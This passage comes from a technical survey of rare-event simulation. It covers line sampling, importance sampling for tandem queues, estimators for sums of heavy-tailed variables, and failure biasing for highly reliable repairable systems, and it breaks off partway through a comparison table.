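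Pradlwarter, Schuëller and colleagues (2007) described the Innsbruck group's own entry, line sampling, in *Application of line sampling simulation method to reliability benchmark problems*. Koutsourelakis, Pradlwarter and Schueller (2004) had introduced the technique in *Reliability of structures in high dimensions, part I*. The analyst picks a direction that leads towards failure, draws random points and follows a line through each in that direction. If a line enters the failure region at distance c and stays there, it contributes Φ(−c), and the average of these values estimates p. If the failure region is a half-space and the direction is right, every line gives the exact answer. A single direction is a poor fit for a first-passage problem, because the best direction differs at each time step.

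The benchmark gave good evidence that sampling methods can handle thousands of variables, but weaker evidence for preferring one method to another, because the inventors ran and tuned their own methods, unlike in the blind challenge of 2019. Oswald (2008), in *Reliability Estimation Methods and their Efficient Implementation*, put importance sampling and all three forms of subset simulation into one program and ran them on linear and hysteretic buildings. In two of the tests, one long and one short, the splitting estimates were biased. The other variants and crude Monte Carlo served as comparisons. Splitting never redraws the shaking before the first crossing, so the samples at later levels may have too few different beginnings, though this may not be the only cause of the bias.

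### Later work on the same problems

Kanjilal and colleagues returned to Problem 2 in 2020. In a version with ten random stiffnesses, a million crude Monte Carlo samples gave a probability of 3.88 × 10⁻⁴ that the first floor moves more than 5.2 centimetres, with a relative error of 5%. Their method reached about the same accuracy with 1,690 dynamic analyses when it fitted a density with 13 parameters, compared with 65 for the more familiar multivariate normal density. With 125 samples per stage, the 13-parameter density gave an average of 3.84 × 10⁻⁴, while the normal density gave 1.70 × 10⁻⁴, less than half the reference.

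The samples have unequal weights. At the method's target spread of weights, 125 samples are equivalent to about 38 equally weighted ones, which is too few to fit 65 numbers. The 4,001 variables of the ground motion did not cause this problem because the Au–Beck sampler does not have to estimate anything about them.

There are now several alternatives to the Au–Beck sampler for linear structures with fixed properties. *First Excursion Probability Sensitivity in Stochastic Linear Dynamics* lists a domain decomposition method, directional importance sampling and multidomain line sampling. *Efficient Estimation of Reliability of Uncertain Linear Structural Systems* (Tatarevic, 2024) considers multidomain line sampling and the Au–Beck sampler for structures with uncertain properties.

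Other recent papers, including *Surface decomposition method for sensitivity analysis of first-passage dynamic reliability* (2025), study how the failure probability changes when a designer alters the structure. For the oscillator with a limit of 0.7 metres, a 1% increase in the standard deviation of the displacement raises the failure probability by about a quarter.

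## Overflow of two queues in series

The Au–Beck sampler works because it covers every half-space through which a linear oscillator can fail. An overflow in a network of queues can also happen in many ways, but there is no similarly convenient list of them. The standard test problem has only two queues, and its exact overflow probability is easy to compute, yet the obvious importance sampling estimator can have infinite variance.

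### One queue

The earlier queue, with arrival probability 1/3 and departure probability 2/3, has probability 1/(2²⁰ − 1) of growing from one customer to 20 before it empties. Swapping the two probabilities is the same as exponential tilting with θ = log 2. Each arrival then multiplies the likelihood ratio by (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2, and each departure multiplies it by 2. A path from 1 to 20 has 19 more arrivals than departures, whatever its length, so every successful path has the same likelihood ratio, 2⁻¹⁹.

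The only remaining randomness is whether a run succeeds. The probability of success is ½/(1 − 2⁻²⁰), and multiplying it by 2⁻¹⁹ gives the exact overflow probability. The relative variance of one run is about 1, so 100 runs give a 10% relative error whether the overflow level is 20 or 200. Crude Monte Carlo would need about 105 million runs for the same error at level 20.

The unsuccessful half of the runs can go too, if the probabilities depend on the state. De Boer and Nicola, in *Adaptive state-dependent importance sampling simulation of Markovian queueing networks*, show that the ideal probability of moving from x to y is

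q(x, y) = P(x, y) h(y)/h(x),

where h(x) is the probability of overflow from state x. Every run then succeeds and has the same weight, h at the starting state. For this queue the ideal arrival probability is 1 with one customer present, 7/9 with two and 5/7 with three, and it soon settles near 2/3. The plain swap is therefore almost ideal except when the queue is nearly empty.

### Two servers and a set of linear equations

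In the tandem problem, customers arrive at rate λ and are served first by server 1 at rate μ₁ and then by server 2 at rate μ₂. Both service rates exceed λ, so the queues are usually short. The rare event is that the total number of customers reaches n before the system empties. Only the order of arrivals and services matters, so the three rates can be scaled to add up to 1 and used as the probabilities that the next step is an arrival, a service at server 1 or a service at server 2. A service at an empty queue, called a wasted service, changes nothing.

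Let h(x₁, x₂) be the probability of overflow with x₁ customers in queue 1 and x₂ in queue 2. It is 1 when x₁ + x₂ = n and 0 when both queues are empty. Where both queues hold customers,

h(x₁, x₂) = λ h(x₁ + 1, x₂) + μ₁ h(x₁ − 1, x₂ + 1) + μ₂ h(x₁, x₂ − 1).

If a queue is empty, its server's term becomes the service rate times h(x₁, x₂). For n = 2 there are two unknowns, and the probability starting from one customer in queue 1 is λ/((λ + μ₁)(λ + μ₂)). This formula is useful for checking a program. Swapping μ₁ and μ₂ does not change the probability, and this holds for every n.

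There are 209 equations for n = 20 and 5,049 for n = 100, which a computer solves almost instantly. For λ = 0.1 and μ₁ = μ₂ = 0.45, Dupuis, Sezer and Wang report overflow probabilities of 6.0 × 10⁻¹² for n = 20 and 3.80 × 10⁻³¹ for n = 50 in *Dynamic importance sampling for queueing networks* (2007). The method requires much more computation as queues are added. De Boer and Nicola count more than 23,000 states for three queues at level 50, and doubling the level multiplies the number by almost eight.

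The reference probability can change tenfold depending on whether the system starts empty or with one customer. Dupuis and colleagues start from an empty system and count any later visit to the empty state as a return. Taken literally, this definition means that a wasted service at the first step ends the run, so the probability is λ times the value starting from one customer. Their published numbers, however, match the one-customer start. Buijsrogge, de Boer and Scheinhardt (2021), in *Importance sampling for Markovian tandem queues using subsolutions*, avoid the ambiguity by starting with one customer in queue 1.

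When both servers have the same rate μ, the solution is close to

p ≈ n(1 − ρ)ρ^(n−1), with ρ = λ/μ.

For λ = 0.04 and μ = 0.48 at level 50, this approximation is 0.2% too high. The factor n appears because nearly every division of the n customers between the two queues is about equally likely at the moment of overflow.

### Swapping the arrival rate with the slower server

In 1989, Parekh and Walrand proposed treating the network like the single queue by swapping the arrival rate with the smaller service rate. The order of the servers does not matter, so we can assume that server 2 is no faster than server 1. The sampling rates are then μ₂ for arrivals, μ₁ for server 1 and λ for server 2.

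Under the swap, each arrival contributes a factor λ/μ₂ to the weight, each service at server 1 contributes 1, and each service at server 2 contributes μ₂/λ. If wasted services never occurred, every successful path would again have the same weight, (λ/μ₂)^(n−1). But a wasted service at server 2 also contributes μ₂/λ, although no customer has left. With W wasted services at server 2, the weight is

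(λ/μ₂)^(n−1) × (μ₂/λ)^W.

A path that spends many steps with queue 2 empty can therefore accumulate a very large weight. For λ = 0.1 and μ₁ = μ₂ = 0.45, each wasted service multiplies the weight by 4.5 and its square by 20.25. Under the swapped rates, each step with queue 2 empty has probability 0.1 of being a wasted service. A run of k wasted services has probability 0.1ᵏ but multiplies the squared weight by 20.25ᵏ. The product, 2.025ᵏ, grows without limit as k increases, so the variance is infinite. The same calculation gives infinite variance whenever λ ≤ μ₂².

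These paths account for a large part of the overflow probability. With λ = 0.04 and both service rates 0.48, overflow at level 50 often begins with queue 1 growing while queue 2 stays nearly empty, with about one wasted service per customer gained. If queue 1 grows to 25 in this way, the weight is inflated by a factor of roughly 12²⁵, or 10²⁷. The swapped rates almost never produce such a path because they mostly build up queue 2, which is only one of the likely routes to overflow.

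Parekh and Walrand saw poor results from the swap for some rates. In 1995, Glasserman and Kou worked out when the swap is asymptotically efficient and found that it isn't, for example, when the two service rates are nearly equal and the arrival rate is small. De Boer proved in 2006 that the variance can be infinite. According to Buijsrogge and colleagues, De Boer's paper also shows that no other fixed set of rates can be asymptotically efficient for two queues.

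De Boer (2000) had encountered the problem in practice in *Analysis and Efficient Simulation of Queueing Models of Telecommunication Systems*. An adaptive method was used to set the fixed rates from earlier samples, and the resulting values were fairly close to the swapped rates. The table shows some of the results for λ = 0.04 and service rates of 0.48.

| Level | Runs | Estimate | Reported relative error | Exact value |
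|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10⁶ | 1.472 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.3% | 1.469 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 25 | 10⁶ | 2.869 × 10⁻²⁵ | 2.8% | 2.872 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| 50 | 10⁵ | 2.08 × 10⁻⁵² | 6% | 6.03 × 10⁻⁵² |
| 50 | 10⁶ | 2.91 × 10⁻⁵² | 5% | 6.03 × 10⁻⁵² |
| 50 | 10⁷ | 4.34 × 10⁻⁵² | 9% | 6.03 × 10⁻⁵² |
| 50 | 10⁸ | 1.16 × 10⁻⁵¹ | 58% | 6.03 × 10⁻⁵² |

At level 12 the method looks excellent. At level 50, the estimate from 100,000 runs is about 30 reported standard errors below the exact value. With 100 million runs, the estimate rises to nearly twice the exact value, probably because those runs included a few paths with huge weights. Ten times as many runs should reduce the relative error by a factor of about three, but here it did not fall. A careful user could therefore have noticed the problem without knowing the exact value, but only by going beyond 100,000 runs.

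### A simpler counterexample

The same failure can occur without queues. Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, constructed examples in which the event can happen in more than one way, and tilting toward the most likely way gives an estimator with a larger variance than crude Monte Carlo, or even an infinite one.

A problem in the same style uses the mean of 100 independent standard normal variables, with the event that it lies above 0.5 or below −0.5. The mean has standard deviation 0.1, so the exact probability is 2Φ(−5) = 5.73 × 10⁻⁷. Tilting every variable with θ = 0.5 centres the sampled mean on 0.5, and a draw with mean m then has weight

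exp(12.5 − 50m).

At m = 0.5 the weight is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. At m = −0.5 it is 1.9 × 10¹⁶, but a draw that low is ten standard deviations from the new centre and has probability 8 × 10⁻²⁴. As in the earlier example with limits at ±4, a sample of 10,000 draws will almost always give an estimate of about half the true value, or 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, with a small standard error.

The true variance can be calculated from the mean squared contribution of one draw, which is about e²⁵/2, or 3.6 × 10¹⁰, and comes nearly all from the lower side. A true relative error of 10% would take about 10²⁵ draws, whereas crude Monte Carlo needs 175 million. With 200 variables instead of 100, the event is rarer, but the mean squared contribution rises to e⁵⁰/2.

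An estimate with such a variance can still be good. If the lower limit is −0.55 instead of −0.5, the lower side holds only 6% of the total probability, so a sample that misses it gives an answer 6% too low, which many engineers would accept. The mean squared contribution is still about 2 × 10¹⁰. This supports the argument of Bai and colleagues that variance can be too strict a criterion when one route clearly dominates. The argument does not apply to the tandem network with equal servers, where dozens of routes have similar probabilities.

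Tilting half of the draws upwards and half downwards fixes the normal example. The weight becomes exp(12.5)/cosh(50m), which is at most 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ when the event occurs, and about 570 draws give a 10% relative error. Chan and Lai (2007), in *Efficient Importance Sampling for Monte Carlo Evaluation of Exceedance Probabilities*, developed mixtures of tilted distributions in response to Glasserman and Wang's examples. Glasserman and Wang's alternatives also give explicit weight to the less likely routes. In 2000, De Boer considered a related idea, dividing the event into parts that are easy to simulate separately, but could not see how to apply it to queues.

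### Sampling rates that depend on the state

Dupuis and colleagues solved the problem by changing the rates where queue 2 is nearly empty. For λ = 0.1 and μ₁ = μ₂ = 0.45 their scheme combines three sets of rates:

| State of the system | Arrivals | Server 1 | Server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most states | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Queue 2 nearly empty | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Both queues nearly empty | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

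Most states keep Parekh and Walrand's swap. When queue 2 is nearly empty, server 2 gets its original rate back, so a wasted service no longer changes the weight. Server 1 slows down instead, which lets queue 1 grow and makes the neglected routes common. If server 1 is faster than server 2, the general formula for the middle row is

(μ₂², λμ₁, μ₂²)/(λμ₁ + 2μ₂²),

and a wasted service at server 2 then reduces the weight slightly.

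These rates come from the control problem of choosing the sampling probabilities in each state to minimise the mean squared weight of the rest of the path. For large n this becomes a differential game, whose Isaacs equation describes how fast the best achievable mean square can decay. Dupuis and colleagues need only a subsolution, a function that satisfies the equation as an inequality throughout the interior and at the edges where a queue is empty. The subsolution guarantees a rate of decay, and its slope in each state determines the sampling rates.

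Parekh and Walrand's rule corresponds to a single sloping plane, which satisfies the equation in the interior but violates the condition along the edge where queue 2 is empty. Dupuis and colleagues add two more planes, one for that edge and one for the corner where both queues are empty, and take the lowest of the three at each point. They then smooth the joins so that the rates change gradually between regions. They prove that the resulting scheme is asymptotically efficient for all stable rates if the smoothing and the width of the edge region shrink at suitable speeds as n grows.

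*Alternative proof and interpretations for a recent state-dependent importance sampling scheme* (De Boer and Scheinhardt, 2007) gives a shorter proof that makes the reason clearer. The logarithm of a path's weight is roughly n/2 times the difference in the function's value between the end of the path and its start. The remaining terms either lower the weight or are small compared with n on paths of ordinary length, so it hardly matters how long the path spent with queue 2 empty.

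Dupuis and colleagues tested the scheme on rates for which the plain swap has infinite variance. For n = 20, they made six estimates from 20,000 runs each. The estimates ranged from 5.5 to 6.3 × 10⁻¹², and all six 95% intervals contained the exact value of 6.0 × 10⁻¹². For n = 50, the estimate was 3.75 × 10⁻³¹ with a standard error of 4%, and the exact value is 3.80 × 10⁻³¹. The user must choose the amount of smoothing. At n = 20, with the middle of their three settings, the edge region contains little more than the states in which queue 2 is empty. They found that results tend to get worse if the smoothing parameter is too small for the given n.

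De Boer's thesis had already proposed estimating the ideal probabilities q(x, y) from simulation instead. The method counts how often each move occurs in successful runs, weights the counts, uses the results as sampling probabilities for the next round and repeats. Estimating separate probabilities for every state would take too many runs, so the method treats all queue lengths of four or more as the same, which leaves 25 groups of states for two queues. At level 100 with the difficult rates above, the fourth round of 10,000 runs gave an estimate of 1.328 × 10⁻¹⁰⁵ with a relative error of 0.7%. The exact value is 1.327 × 10⁻¹⁰⁵.

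The early rounds were less reliable. The first gave an estimate eight times too low, although its reported relative error was only 25%. De Boer and Nicola also warn that the counts can miss possible moves. If a move should occur in 10% of visits to a state and the sample contains only five visits, there is a 59% chance that the move never appears. Its sampling probability then becomes zero and stays zero in every later round, which can bias the final estimate. Their program guards against this by using counts from neighbouring states.

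Dupuis and colleagues' scheme needs no such training and comes with a proof, but someone has to construct the subsolution for each new type of network. *Importance sampling for non-Markovian tandem queues using subsolutions* (Buijsrogge, de Boer and Scheinhardt, 2019) extends the approach to queues with non-exponential arrival and service times. Their 2021 paper derives a family of efficient schemes for the original problem, so the three sets of rates in the table are one choice among many. It also cites an algorithm by Blanchet that achieves bounded relative error. The algorithm runs the network backwards in time, and the reversed process is known for this network but not for the non-exponential ones.

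### The tandem network as a test problem

Kroese and Nicola, in *Efficient simulation of a tandem Jackson network*, call the two-queue network a convenient reference model for testing rare-event methods. One reason is that a tester can vary rarity through n and, separately, difficulty through the three rates. Testing the swap only at rates for which it is efficient would not reveal any problem with it, and testing at difficult rates but stopping at level 12 might not either.

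Papers also use this network for different events, whose reference probabilities are not interchangeable. Kroese and Nicola estimate the probability that queue 2 alone exceeds a high level before it empties. *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling* (2025) tests a learned sampler on the long-run probability that the total is above a level, which is defined without a restart at the empty state. *A General Framework for Importance Sampling with Markov Random Walks* (2023) uses the original event, with a family of rates that has one constant parameter but adjusts automatically at the edges.

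Splitting has trouble with the tandem network for a related reason. The natural intermediate thresholds are total numbers of customers, such as 10, 20, 30 and 40, but states with the same total can have very different probabilities of overflow. With λ = 0.04, service rates of 0.48 and an overflow level of 50, solving the linear equations shows that overflow is about 24 times as likely from 25 customers in queue 1 as from 25 in queue 2. Splitting on the total therefore uses much of its computing time on runs that are unlikely to overflow. De Boer and Nicola cite a theorem that the best thresholds join states with equal overflow probabilities, but these probabilities are the unknowns to be estimated. In general, splitting works well only if its thresholds are consistent with the most likely path to the event, and even then it often fails to be asymptotically efficient.

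## Sums of heavy-tailed random variables

Exponential tilting sometimes has infinite variance on the tandem network, and it can't be used for heavy-tailed variables, which describe insurance claims and traffic in data networks. The standard test problem for these variables is to find the probability that a sum S_n of n independent copies of a positive variable X exceeds a high level x.

### One large value

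A variable X is heavy-tailed if E[exp(θX)] is infinite for every positive θ. Its tail is F̄(x) = P(X > x), and its density is f.

| Distribution | Tail F̄(x) | Mean | Level exceeded with probability 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | (1 + x)^(−α) | 2 | 9,999 |
| Lognormal, standard | Φ(−log x) | 1.65 | 116 |
| Weibull, β = 0.5 | exp(−x^β) | 2 | 191 |
| Exponential (light-tailed) | exp(−x/2) | 2 | 28 |

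A Weibull variable is heavy-tailed only if its shape β is below 1.

Tilting fails because its normalising constant, E[exp(θX)], is infinite for every θ > 0. The constant is the integral of exp(θx)f(x). For the Pareto variable with θ = 0.01, this integrand falls until x = 249 and then rises without limit. A smaller θ only moves the turning point further out.

The three heavy-tailed distributions are also subexponential, which means that P(S_n > x)/(nF̄(x)) tends to 1 as x grows, for every n. Since nF̄(x) is roughly the probability that at least one variable exceeds x, a very large sum nearly always contains one value that is large enough alone, while the others are ordinary. Probabilists call this the principle of one big jump. By contrast, when the mean of 100 normal variables, which are light-tailed, reaches 0.5, all of them have typically shifted a little.

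### Problems with closed-form answers

A Lévy variable of scale c has the same distribution as c/Z², where Z is standard normal. It exceeds x when |Z| is below √(c/x), so F̄(x) = erf(√(c/(2x))), where erf is the error function. The sum of n independent Lévy variables is again a Lévy variable, with scale n²c, which gives

P(S_n > x) = erf(n√(c/(2x))).

For small z, erf(z) is close to 2z/√π, so a target probability of 10⁻⁶ requires z = 8.86 × 10⁻⁷. With n = 10 and c = 1, this gives x = n²c/(2z²) = 6.37 × 10¹³.

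The one-jump formula nF̄(x) overestimates the probability here by a relative error of only 2.6 × 10⁻¹³, and by only 0.26% even when the probability is 0.1. The Lévy problem is therefore useful for checking a program, but it can't be used to tell a good estimator from one that merely returns nF̄(x).

Two Pareto variables with α = 1 make a more demanding test. Integrating over one of them gives

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) = 2/(x + 2) + 2 log(1 + x)/(x + 2)².

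At x = 100 this is 0.02050, while the one-jump formula gives 0.01980, which is 3.4% too low.

### Where the one-jump formula is poor

The error can be much larger for Weibull and lognormal sums. *Simulating Heavy Tailed Processes Using Delayed Hazard Rate Twisting* (Juneja, Shahabuddin and Chandra, 1999) studies sums of a random number N of Weibull variables with β = 0.5, where P(N = n) = (1 − ρ)ρⁿ. An insurer's probability of ruin can take this form, as can the waiting time in a single-server queue, where ρ is the fraction of time the server is busy. The one-jump formula becomes ρF̄(x)/(1 − ρ), which compares with the paper's simulation for ρ = 0.75 as follows.

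| Level x | Simulation, 10 million runs | One-jump formula | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.59 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.36 × 10⁻⁴ | 70% too low |
| 200 | 4.55 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.16 × 10⁻⁶ | 52% too low |
| 400 | 9.49 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.18 × 10⁻⁹ | 35% too low |
| 800 | 2.02 × 10⁻¹² | 1.56 × 10⁻¹² | 23% too low |

For ten standard lognormal variables and x = 100, the formula gives 2.06 × 10⁻⁵, which is too low by more than a factor of two. The largest variable typically needs to reach only about 85, because the other nine add up to 14.8 on average, and reaching 85 is 2.1 times as likely as reaching 100. At x = 1,000, where the probability is below 3 × 10⁻¹¹, the formula is still about 10% too low.

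Asmussen and Kortschak (2012), in *On Error Rates in Rare Event Simulation with Heavy Tails*, give a correction that allows for the average size of the other variables:

P(S_n > x) ≈ nF̄(x) + n(n − 1)E[X]f(x).

The correction is stated for regularly varying tails, which fall like a power of x apart from a slowly changing factor. It works well for Pareto sums at high levels. In the lognormal example, it raises the estimate by 71%, but the estimate is still too low.

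Most sums of Pareto or lognormal variables need a numerical reference value. For two variables, quadrature can compute P(S₂ > x) = F̄(x) + ∫₀ˣ f(y)F̄(x − y) dy to many digits. Each additional variable requires another integration of this kind on a grid. Many papers use a long simulation instead.

### The Asmussen–Kroese estimator

*Improved Algorithms for Rare Event Simulation with Heavy Tails* (Asmussen and Kroese, 2006) introduced the most widely used simulation method for these sums. The method calculates the probability that a single very large term pushes the sum over the threshold, instead of sampling that term.

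1. Each of the n variables is equally likely to be the largest, so P(S_n > x) equals n times the probability that S_n > x and X_n is the largest.
2. Draw only the other n − 1 variables. Let M be their maximum and S their sum.
3. For X_n to be the largest and also take the total above x, it must exceed both M and x − S. The probability of this is F̄(max(M, x − S)).

The estimate is the average over many draws of

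Z = nF̄(max(M, x − S)).

There is no likelihood ratio, and every draw contributes something.

For a Pareto tail, the relative error is bounded. If M is below x/n, then S is below (n − 1)x/n, so x − S is above x/n. The maximum of M and x − S is therefore at least x/n, so Z is at most nF̄(x/n). For large x, this bound is about n^α times the true probability, however rare the event.

Asmussen and Kroese prove that the relative error is bounded for all regularly varying tails, even when the number of terms in the sum is random, provided that number has enough finite moments. They say this appears to be the first such result for heavy tails. Asmussen and Kortschak calculate how fast the relative error goes to zero as x grows. In the Lévy problem above, their formula implies that a single draw has a relative error of about 0.06%.

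The bound fails for Weibull tails because F̄(x/n)/F̄(x) grows without limit. For a fixed number of terms, Asmussen and Kroese prove logarithmic efficiency if β is below log(3/2)/log 2, or about 0.585. In the critical draws, one of the other variables is near x/2. These draws have probability about exp(−(x/2)^β) and give a Z of similar size, so they add about exp(−3(x/2)^β) to E[Z²]. This contribution must not exceed the squared probability, about exp(−2x^β), so 3/2^β must be at least 2.

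*Efficient simulation of tail probabilities for sums of log-elliptical risks* (2014) proposes a modified version for lognormal variables, including correlated ones, and proves that its relative error goes to zero.

### Importance sampling without exponential tilting

Juneja and colleagues replace exp(θx) with exp(θΛ(x)), where Λ(x) = −log F̄(x). The normalising integral is finite for θ < 1 and equals 1/(1 − θ), and the new tail is F̄(x)^(1 − θ). They call this hazard-rate twisting because it multiplies the hazard rate, f/F̄, by 1 − θ. A Pareto variable remains Pareto with a smaller exponent. For a sum of n variables, they choose θ = 1 − n/Λ(x), which lowers the exponent from 1.5 to 0.54 when n = 5 and x = 9,999.

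The method is logarithmically efficient for fixed n and covers the Pareto, lognormal and Weibull families. However, it makes the tails of all n variables heavier when only one variable needs to be large, and the other n − 1 add noise to the weight. Asmussen and Kroese calculate that for Pareto sums, twisting one variable instead of all n reduces the squared relative error by a factor of order (log x)^(n−1). When the number of terms is random, plain twisting can do worse than crude Monte Carlo. Juneja and colleagues therefore developed delayed twisting, which changes the distribution only above a cut-off. A weighted variant also moves some probability from below the cut-off to above it.

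Bassamboo, Juneja and Zeevi (2007), in *On the Efficiency Loss of State-independent Importance Sampling*, studied a related rare event, in which a random walk with heavy-tailed steps and downward drift exceeds a high level before going below zero. They proved that no sampler that draws every step independently from one common distribution can be logarithmically efficient for this problem.

The sampler has to make large jumps more common, which makes ordinary steps less likely. Each ordinary step then multiplies the weight by slightly more than 1 on average. If the walk takes many ordinary steps before its big jump, these factors multiply to an enormous weight.

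If α = 1.5 and downward steps have a light tail, such a sampler scores at most 1.6 on the scale where crude Monte Carlo scores 1 and an efficient method scores 2. At a score of 1.6, estimating the probability of an event 100,000 times rarer takes about 100 times as many runs for the same accuracy. The theorem does not cover sums of a fixed number of variables, for which hazard-rate twisting is efficient.

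The usual remedy is to let the sampling distribution depend on the current state, as with the tandem queues. Bassamboo and colleagues approximate the ideal probabilities q(x, y) with a one-jump formula and test the result on a queue whose exact overflow probabilities they calculate from linear equations. With a Pareto exponent of 2, an overflow level of 1,000 and a server busy 30% of the time, 500,000 runs gave an estimated probability of 3.19 × 10⁻⁸ with a 95% interval of ±0.006%. Three of the 18 intervals did not contain the exact value, all at the lower overflow level of 100, where the approximation is less accurate.

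*Efficient rare-event simulation for the maximum of heavy-tailed random walks* (Blanchet and Glynn, 2008) develops a state-dependent sampler for the probability that the walk ever exceeds a given level, and proves that its relative error goes to zero. The impossibility theorem rules out only those state-independent samplers that draw independent steps from one common distribution. *State-independent Importance Sampling for Random Walks with Regularly Varying Increments* (2012) presents others that are provably efficient, simpler than the state-dependent samplers, and perform at least as well.

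### Numerical comparisons

Asmussen and Kroese compared four methods on the waiting time in a queue, using 10 million runs for each. The table shows half the width of the 95% interval as a percentage of the estimate, for a Pareto tail with α = 1.5 and ρ = 0.5. The order-statistics method, an earlier one from 1997, draws all the variables, discards the largest and calculates the probability that a replacement would take the sum above x.

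| One-jump formula | Asmussen–Kroese estimate | Asmussen–Kroese | Order statistics | Twisting one variable | Weighted delayed twisting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1.261 × 10⁻² | 0.077% | 0.161% | 0.234% | 0.282% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.003 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.044% | 0.201% | 0.302% | 0.514% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1.000 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.044% | 0.152% | 0.381% | 0.703% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 1.000 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.044% | 0.149% | 0.446% | 0.854% |

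In the last row, weighted delayed twisting would need nearly 400 times as many runs to match the Asmussen–Kroese estimator. The remaining 0.044% comes almost entirely from randomness in the number of terms. Fixing in advance how many runs use each number of terms reduces this figure to less than 0.0005% in the last two rows.

The advantage shrinks as the tail gets lighter. For a Weibull tail with β = 0.75, which is above the critical value, and ρ = 0.75, the interval for the rarest case was ±44% after 10 million runs, compared with ±71% for weighted delayed twisting.

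The printed estimates for β = 0.5 and β = 0.75 also appear to be swapped. For β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.25, the table gives 2.05 × 10⁻⁵ at a level of about 108, but Juneja and colleagues found 1.68 × 10⁻⁵ at level 100, and the probability cannot increase with the level. The table for β = 0.75 contains a plausible value for this case, 1.11 × 10⁻⁵. Using the printed column for β = 0.5 as a reference would give errors of up to a factor of about 19,000.

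Dupuis, Leder and Wang (2007), in *Importance Sampling for Sums of Random Variables with Regularly Varying Tails*, draw the variables one at a time. Each variable before the last comes either from its original distribution or from that distribution restricted to values that cover at least a fraction *a* of the remaining distance to the level the sum must exceed. The last variable must cover whatever distance remains. If *a* is close enough to 1, the mean squared weight comes as close as desired to the theoretical minimum as the level rises.

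They compared the sampler with the Asmussen–Kroese estimator and weighted delayed twisting, using 20,000 runs each, and took their "true values" from 500,000 runs of the first two. One case has α = 1.5, four terms on average and a level of 1,000:

| Method | Estimate | Reported standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1.286 × 10⁻⁴ | |
| Dupuis and colleagues | 1.279 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.001 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Asmussen–Kroese | 1.289 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.008 × 10⁻⁴ |
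| Weighted delayed twisting | 1.297 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.075 × 10⁻⁴ |

The new sampler has by far the smallest standard error, but its estimate is seven standard errors below the reference. Averaging Asmussen and Kortschak's correction over the number of terms also gives 1.286 × 10⁻⁴, so the reference is right and the sampler's estimate is 0.5% too low.

The cause is probably the choice of a, which was 0.997 here. If an early variable reaches 990 and later ones add 15, the total exceeds 1,000. But 990 is too small for the restricted distribution and extremely rare under the original one, so 20,000 runs will almost never include such a path. Paths of this kind have a total probability of about 8 × 10⁻⁷, close to the whole shortfall. Dupuis and colleagues warn that setting a to 1 would ruin the sampler's performance, and at a level of 1,000, a value of 0.997 already causes a milder form of this problem.

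An error of 0.5% would not matter in most applications, but it matters when ranking methods by standard error, because part of the sampler's apparent advantage comes from never sampling some paths.

### Later estimators

Later methods are usually compared with the Asmussen–Kroese estimator. *Improving the Asmussen–Kroese-Type Simulation Estimators* (Ghamami and Ross, 2012) refined it for non-negative variables. *Rare tail approximation using asymptotics and $L^1$ polar coordinates* (2018) calls it the most competitive alternative and compares against it on sums of 12 lognormal, 16 Pareto and 8 Weibull variables. The variables in the lognormal and Pareto sums have different distributions, so one term eventually dominates.

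Other work extends importance sampling beyond simple sums. *Achieving Efficiency in Black Box Simulation of Distribution Tails* (2021) notes that many earlier heavy-tail methods require independent variables, and proposes samplers for models known only through their outputs. *State-dependent Importance Sampling for Estimating Expectations of Functionals of Sums* (2022) considers both the probability that a sum of independent variables crosses a level and other quantities that depend on the sum. Wang and Rhee (2023), in *Importance Sampling Strategy for Heavy-Tailed Systems with Catastrophe Principle*, use newer large-deviations theory to design samplers for heavy-tailed systems, where the classical theory does not give useful bounds.

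## Repairable systems and networks with very reliable parts

In the queue and random-walk problems, overflow becomes rarer as the level rises. The systems in this section keep the same size and layout, and failure becomes rarer as their parts become more reliable. Some are machines whose parts fail and are repaired. Others are networks whose links either work or fail, with no repair.

### A machine with repairs

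In the standard model, parts fail at low constant rates and repairs take little time. The model is a Markov chain whose state shows which parts are down. The rare event is that, after the first part fails, the whole system fails before every part works again. If this event has probability p, the mean time to system failure is the average time until either system failure or full repair, divided by p.

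Take a cooling unit with four pumps in one housing. Each pump fails at a rate of a = 10⁻³ per hour and the housing cracks at a rate of b = 10⁻⁹ per hour. One mechanic repairs pumps one at a time, at a rate of 1 per hour. The unit fails if the housing cracks or all four pumps are down. Let hⱼ be the probability of system failure from a state with j pumps down. Then

- (1 + 3a + b)h₁ = b + 3a h₂
- (1 + 2a + b)h₂ = b + 2a h₃ + h₁
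- (1 + a + b)h₃ = b + a + h₂

and p = (b + 4a h₁)/(b + 4a). The solution is p = 2.57 × 10⁻⁷, and 97% of it comes from the housing cracking before any pump fails.

The number of equations grows quickly. With nᵢ parts of type i, the number of states is the product of all the (nᵢ + 1), as Tuffin, L'Ecuyer and Sandmann note in *Robustness Properties for Simulations of Highly Reliable Systems*. In *Techniques for Fast Simulation of Models of Highly Dependable Systems*, Nicola, Shahabuddin and Nakayama (2001) describe a widely used test problem, a computer with eight processors, four disk controllers and 24 disks, each of which can fail in two ways. Counting the failed parts of each kind gives 92 billion combinations. But a curator who needs only p can merge all the failed states into one, which leaves about 656,000 working combinations, multiplied by a small factor to track which part is under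 repair. That is few enough to compute an exact reference value.

### Simple and balanced failure biasing

When a part is broken, the next event is almost always a repair. Lewis and Böhm introduced failure biasing in 1984. It is a form of importance sampling that gives failures a fixed total probability, typically one half, whenever a repair is possible. Simple failure biasing divides this total among the individual failures in proportion to their original probabilities. When all parts work, the next event has to be a failure, so the method leaves the probabilities unchanged.

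For the cooling unit, simple biasing makes pump failures common. A run starting with one pump down reaches four pumps down about a quarter of the time. But the probability that the housing cracks first is still 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, and a later crack is almost as unlikely. There is a 99% chance that the housing never cracks in 10,000 runs.

| 10,000 runs | Simple biasing | Balanced biasing |
|---|---|---|
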